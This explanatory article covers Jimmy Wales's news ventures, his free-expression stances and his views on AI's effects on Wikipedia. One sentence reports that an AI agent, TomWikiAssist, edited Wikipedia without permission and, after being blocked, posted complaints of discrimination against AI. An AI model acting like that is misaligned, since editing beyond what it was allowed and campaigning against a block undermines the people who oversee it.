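Wikia had closed its own search engine seven years earlier, so it was no longer an obvious rival or customer. But it still hosted a huge number of wikis that readers needed to search, and they ran on the same software as Wikipedia. The foundation publishes that software for anyone to use, so Wikia could have gained from better search without special treatment, as could every other company that ran a wiki. The editors were right that Wales had an interest to declare, but this does not show that he backed the project for Wikia's sake, and their complaint about secrecy was much stronger.

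### WikiTribune and WT.Social

Wales had long been interested in news. In November 2004, after an online vote by volunteers, the foundation launched Wikinews, a wiki for news reports. Wales wanted contributors to write each story "as a news story, as opposed to an encyclopedia article". The project never became very popular. The Signpost (2025) counted just over 700 active editors across 31 languages, and the foundation closed Wikinews in 2026.

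In 2017 Wales tried again with WikiTribune, a separate venture meant to fight fake news. This time he hired professional journalists to work with volunteers "side-by-side as equals", writing stories as events unfolded and editing them live, while the community checked the facts. The site asked readers for money instead of selling advertisements.

After about a year with paid staff, WikiTribune laid off its journalists in October 2018 and tried to carry on with volunteers. A year later Wales launched WT.Social, a social network without advertisements where members could share news and correct misleading headlines. He argued that networks funded by advertising have a reason to promote whatever keeps people scrolling, even if it is false or makes them angry.

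Several hundred thousand people signed up for WT.Social in its first two months, which was impressive for a new site with no advertising budget. But many people join a social network out of curiosity and never post, and WT.Social did not become a serious competitor to Facebook or Twitter. Wales later rebuilt it as Trust Café, which has stayed small.

### Why Wikipedia was hard to repeat

All these projects relied on volunteers, and most let people edit one another's work. Only Fandom has come close to Wikipedia's success. With so few cases, any explanation is partly guesswork, but the kind of work each project required of its volunteers probably mattered a lot.

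A fact that somebody adds to Wikipedia or Fandom may still be useful ten years later, and the rest of the article can wait. A news story needs several people to be available on the same day, and few readers will want it a week later. Volunteers also have jobs, and most cannot leave work at short notice to call a ministry or attend a trial.

Wikinews makes this explanation more convincing. It was a non-profit with Wikipedia's software, a free licence and access to Wikipedia's pool of editors, yet it struggled for two decades. WikiTribune's difficulties therefore probably had more to do with news itself than with Wales's decision to mix paid and unpaid writers, although running out of money to pay the journalists must have added to them.

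Wikipedia also faced less competition than the later projects. In 2001 no free online encyclopedia was very good, so even a patchy one was worth reading. By 2008 Google already worked well, and by 2019 most people who wanted a social network belonged to one. An encyclopedia with only a few thousand articles is still somewhat useful, but a social network is not much use if none of your friends are on it.

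Wales has suggested a further reason, that Wikipedia started in obscurity. He told C-SPAN that for the first couple of years "nobody cared what we were doing", so the volunteers could make mistakes and experiment. Wikinews, by contrast, attracted attention in its early days because Wikipedia was already famous. The same must have been true of WikiTribune and WT.Social. But this can only be a small part of the explanation, since fame also brought WT.Social more new members than most start-ups attract.

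## Why do people ask Wales about AI, and what does Wales say?

Journalists ask Wales about AI mainly because developers train models on Wikipedia, and because chatbots now answer many of the questions that used to bring readers to it. He had already been speaking publicly about who controls information online for nearly two decades when chatbots became popular.

### Free access and free expression

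In 2004 Wales told Slashdot readers that Wikipedia was working towards a world in which everyone on the planet had free access to the sum of all human knowledge. This aim soon brought the site into conflict with governments. In 2006, while Wikipedia was blocked in China, Wales refused to remove political material to get it unblocked, although Google had just opened a censored search engine there. Wales had less to lose than Google, since Wikipedia had no advertising revenue. China has blocked every language edition since 2019.

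In May 2014 the European Union's highest court created the "right to be forgotten". A Spanish man had complained that searching for his name on Google still brought up a 1998 newspaper notice about debts he had long since settled. The court ruled that he could ask Google to remove the link from those results, even though the notice was lawful and stayed online. Wales called this censorship. He joined Google's advisory council on the ruling and objected that the law made a private company the judge of people's rights to privacy and expression. That is a good objection, but the ruling did allow for the public's interest in people with a role in public life. Wales also claimed more broadly that nobody should be able to suppress links to true information, which is harder to defend when the link is about a private person's old debt.

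He has also defended encryption. When the British government proposed in 2012 that internet providers should record which websites people visited, Wales told a parliamentary committee that Wikipedia would respond by encrypting its connections to Britain. With encryption, a provider can see that somebody is visiting Wikipedia but not which article they have opened. It also stops governments from blocking single articles, so they have to block the whole site or leave it alone. Wikipedia began encrypting all its traffic in 2015.

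In December 2014, Wales shared the $1 million Dubai prize with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. The prize led Wales to start a free-expression charity, and he put his half of the money towards it.

Other honours were less complicated. Time magazine put Wales on its list of the 100 most influential people in 2006, and the Internet Hall of Fame admitted him in 2013. He won the Dan David Prize, a $1 million Israeli award, in 2015 for his part in the information revolution. In 2017 the British Academy, the UK's national body for the humanities and social sciences, gave him its President's Medal. This marked a considerable change in scholarly opinion, as most of Nupedia's academic advisers had not wanted to be involved with a wiki.

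In April 2025 a US federal prosecutor, Edward Martin, accused the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, of letting foreign actors spread propaganda, and implied that it might lose its tax exemption. Wales told the New Statesman that October that he was "not that worried", because much more controversial organisations had kept theirs.

### The Seven Rules of Trust

Wales's first book, *The Seven Rules of Trust*, which he wrote with the Canadian writer Dan Gardner, was published in October 2025. It argues that a decline in trust has harmed societies, and that organisations can rebuild trust by following rules Wales draws largely from Wikipedia. One rule is to have a clear purpose. Another is to "make it personal", which on Wikipedia means that editors treat one another as individuals and think about who will read their work.

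The transparency rule is hardest to follow when an organisation has something to hide. Wales gives the example of Airbnb, the home-rental company, which responded defensively after a guest damaged a host's property. He says it recovered only when it admitted the mistake and made real changes.

The book takes a cheerful view of human nature. Wales writes that Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher who thought people needed a powerful ruler to make them cooperate, was "mostly wrong". He calls himself a "pathological optimist" and told the Spanish technology site Xataka that he needs pessimists around to remind him that not everything is going well (Mohorte 2026, *Jimmy Wales, fundador de Wikipedia y premio Xataka Leyenda 2026*).

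Wikipedia is a slightly misleading model for other organisations, because it risks so little by trusting strangers. If someone vandalises an article, another editor can restore the old version in seconds. Airbnb hosts cannot undo damage to a flat that way, so the company had to promise them compensation as well as admit its mistake.

### What AI changes for Wikipedia

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Wikipedia suits this well because it is large, fairly reliable and free to reuse. Wales welcomes the training, which he called "good for the world" in November 2026, according to Última Hora's *El fundador de Wikipedia cree que si la IA lee esa enciclopedia* (2026). He likes to add that a model trained only on Twitter, now X, would be stupid and angry.

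Wales worries that AI models will absorb Wikipedia's biases. Only about 20 percent of its biographies are of women, and these tend to be shorter and include more about family and appearance. In BBC Science Focus' *How AI could soon be used by Wikipedia, according to its founder*, he urged developers to think hard about this.

The immediate problem is that people who get their answer from a chatbot or an AI summary may never open the Wikipedia article. Human traffic to Wikipedia has fallen by 8 percent, according to *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026), a June AFP report on TechCentral.ie. The figure appears to date from October 2025, when Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation compared several months of page views with the same months of 2024. Miller found the fall after the foundation had improved its methods for telling bots from people. He blamed search engines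 that answer questions directly, but also younger people looking for information on video platforms, so AI is probably not responsible for all of the fall. The figure also counts page views rather than people, and is now more than a year old.

Wales told AFP that the fall was "meaningful" but "not a disaster". Wikipedia is funded by donations, so it does not lose money with every missed visit, as a site with advertisements would.

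In July 2026, at Wikimania, the annual conference of Wikipedia's volunteers, he named three challenges that AI poses. The first was this loss of visibility. For 20 years people had come to read an article and some had stayed to edit, so fewer readers eventually means fewer editors. Wales said editors must be much more welcoming to newcomers in response, and admitted that they had sometimes been unfriendly when Wikipedia had more than enough visitors.

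The second challenge was the load AI companies put on the servers by copying pages in bulk. Wales expects personal AI agents, which do research for their owners, to add to it. Someone who used to read three or four articles a month might soon read none, while their agent reads 50. The foundation can negotiate with a large company but hardly with millions of individuals, and an agent's owner never sees the banner asking for a donation. If Wales is right about agents, falling readership threatens Wikipedia's income more than his remarks to AFP suggested.

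The third was "AI slop", poor machine-written text that people add to articles. Wales wanted editors to deal with it without getting so angry that they overlooked good uses of AI. He had told the New Statesman that most of the slop came from well-meaning people rather than from an organised campaign.

Wales is also fairly relaxed about how chatbots affect readers. In August 2026 he told Fortune that he uses AI extensively, including for programming as a hobby, and that it makes him more active because he can ask follow-up questions. He conceded that not everyone would use it that way. Ilario Valdelli of Wikimedia Switzerland, who sat on the same Wikimania panel, thinks AI makes people feel there is nothing left to check. As an encyclopedist who enjoys asking questions, Wales is probably not a typical user, so his experience is weak evidence for which of them is right.

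### Can AI write an encyclopedia?

Wales's main objection to AI-written articles is hallucination, in which a language model presents a false statement as fact. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said Wikipedia would not consider letting AI write its articles. In June he told AFP that newer models hallucinated less but that the problem was still "very, very bad". In September he repeated that AI was not reliable enough to write articles, according to Valledaostaglocal.it's *Intelligenza artificiale, fondatore di Wikipedia* (2026).

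Wales told Fortune that absurd AI errors do little harm, because nobody would believe that Taylor Swift was the first person on Mars. But a reader could easily miss a wrong name for one of her relatives, or an album that a model had made up, he said. He added that errors become more common as the subject becomes more obscure.

His example came from the German Wikipedia, where a new editor was adding references to books. Some of the ISBNs were wrong, which at first looked like typing errors. Then other editors discovered that the books did not exist. The new editor had asked an AI tool for references without knowing that it could invent them. The editor apologised and was not banned.

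Invented ISBNs can look like typing errors because both usually fail the same check. The last digit of a modern 13-digit ISBN is chosen so that when the digits are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, the results add up to a multiple of 10. A single mistyped digit always breaks this rule, and a number made up at random breaks it nine times out of ten. The check therefore catches most invented numbers, but somebody has to look for the book to tell them from typing errors.

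False references are especially damaging on Wikipedia because editors rely on references to check everything else. A claim that cites a book and page number looks as though somebody has already checked it, so editors are less likely to challenge it than an unsourced one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gives good theoretical support for the point about obscure subjects. It considers facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, and shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong after its first stage of training. A model can avoid such errors by admitting that it does not know, but admitting this earns no credit on the usual tests, which therefore reward guessing. On one set of short factual questions, an older OpenAI model answered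 75 percent wrongly, while a newer one answered 26 percent wrongly, largely because it declined to answer about half of them.

Those 2025 models answered from memory. The models of late 2026 are much stronger and can search the web, so one with access to a library catalogue could have found that the German books did not exist. Wales describes models as predicting the most likely next word, which leaves out their ability to search. He also did not give Fortune or AFP an error rate, so "too high" is his judgement of what Wikipedia needs. A fairer test would have current models write articles on obscure subjects with search tools, and have experienced editors check every claim and source.

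Wikipedia's rules are close to Wales's position. In March 2026 the English edition banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. According to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026), there are two exceptions: editors may use a model to help with translation, and to polish their own writing if it adds no content. Editors later blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission, and it then published posts complaining of discrimination against AI. Wales admits that the ban is hard to enforce because nobody can reliably detect AI-written text. Editors mostly have to judge the quality of the work.

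Wales is much keener on AI as an assistant. He has experimented with a tool that checks a short article against its sources for missing information and unsupported statements, and told BBC Science Focus that it was "pretty good at that". He has also suggested using AI to search Wikipedia for bias and to alert editors to news on niche subjects. In each case, a person decides what to change, so a mistake by the model wastes some time but does not reach readers.

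Wikipedia already lets software act alone on some simpler tasks. At Wikimania, Chris Albon, who runs machine learning at the Wikimedia Foundation, described a tool that undoes probable vandalism. Each community chooses how certain the tool must be before it undoes an edit. The Turkish edition has set the threshold at about 98.5 percent, which lets some vandalism through but spares most honest edits.

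Some editors think Wales is too enthusiastic about AI. In August 2025 he suggested that it could help explain to newcomers why a reviewer had rejected their draft, and posted a sample from ChatGPT. Other editors found mistakes in its advice, and one called the idea the antithesis of Wikipedia. They had a point, since newcomers are the least able to spot bad advice about the rules. Whoever ran TomWikiAssist evidently wanted to go much further than Wales in using AI.

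Netha Hussain, a doctor who edits medical articles, agrees with Wales on some uses of AI but not others. She told the Wikimania audience that AI saved her a lot of time on categories and other routine work. But she said it sometimes produced useless sentences in her native Malayalam and was widening the gap between large and small languages. Wales accepted the criticism of machine translation but was more hopeful, because the technology had improved dramatically even in smaller languages.

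### Why Wikipedia can charge AI companies

Wales wants AI companies to "pay their fair share". This is consistent with giving Wikipedia away, because the free licence covers the text but not the use of the foundation's servers, which the companies also rely on. The foundation cannot charge for permission to copy the articles, since the licence already gives it. If the foundation sold the text, the first buyer could legally give it to everyone else. But the licence does not oblige the foundation to answer millions of requests a day at its donors' expense.

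Bots also cost the foundation more to serve than human readers do. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centres around the world, where it can deliver them cheaply. People mostly read those pages, but bots also request obscure ones, which the foundation has to fetch from its main data centres. In April 2025 it reported that bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic.

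The Wikimedia Foundation's solution is Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells companies fast, high-volume access to the content in a form that suits their systems. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, alongside Google. Wales told Fortune that donors who give about $10 each should not have to subsidise large technology companies. He also said that most big AI developers were beginning to treat Wikipedia fairly. The foundation has started to block some of those that don't.

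Wales told AFP that Wikipedia had been "very successful" in signing such agreements. Lane Becker, who negotiates them, was less upbeat at Wikimania, saying the foundation bargains at a disadvantage because companies dislike paying for something they already have for free. Payment also doesn't address the volunteers' other complaint, that chatbots often repeat their work without showing the sources.

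Wales does not want to solve the problem by changing the licence. He told the Wikimania audience that Wikipedia's principles mattered more than ever and compared a retreat from free content to rewriting article titles as clickbait.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its AI model Grok, in October 2025. Musk considers Wikipedia biased to the left and argues that machines can be more objective than people. He had promised that Grokipedia would be a "massive improvement" on Wikipedia. Wales wished him luck. In New Delhi in February 2026, Wales called Grokipedia "a cartoon imitation of an encyclopedia", according to Gizmodo's *An Unbothered Jimmy Wales Calls Grokipedia a Cartoon Imitation of Wikipedia*.

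In August Wales told Fortune that he rejected Musk's claim because Grokipedia seems to reflect some of Musk's unusual political views, and because outsiders do not know what xAI trained the model on or what instructions it gave. Albon also objects that the hard part of an encyclopedia is judging sources. He said that one Grokipedia article about Russia had cited the Kremlin, which a volunteer would have recognised at once as a biased source.

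Wales is not a neutral judge of a competitor, and people can be biased too. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that when he complained about the "Gaza genocide" article, one editor told him to show his homework. Anybody can read that argument and see who changed the article. This is the real advantage of Wikipedia's method over Grokipedia's, though it does not guarantee neutrality.

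### Regulation and extreme risks

Wales has long been sceptical of AI regulation. In 2023, while the European Union was debating its AI Act, he predicted that the law would "completely leave Europe behind the US", according to ITPro's *Wikipedia co-founder warns that the USA could run away with AI development*. In November 2025 he said that authoritarian governments and regulation were a bigger threat to the open web than AI.

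A year later he defended open AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify. He said they were only a few months behind the best closed ones, and that some of the alarm about them was familiar anti-competitive behaviour by would-be monopolists. Zazoom's *Il papà di Wikipedia attacca i colossi dell’IA* (2026), an extract from an Italian newspaper article, presents this as an attack on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, though Wales named nobody.

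He is right about the gap, and companies that sell access to closed models stand to gain from restrictions on open ones. But the charge fits OpenAI and Anthropic poorly. By July 2026 OpenAI had signed an open letter on the subject with Nvidia and Palantir. Anthropic had not, but Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had never advocated a ban. Amodei did dispute the claim that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. That disagreement matters more than anyone's motives, because a developer can withdraw a closed model that proves dangerous but cannot recall copies of an open one.

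Wales called only some of the alarm about AI anti-competitive, so it is unclear how seriously he takes the rest. His 2026 interviews with Fortune and AFP covered errors, traffic and money, but not whether people might lose control of advanced AI.
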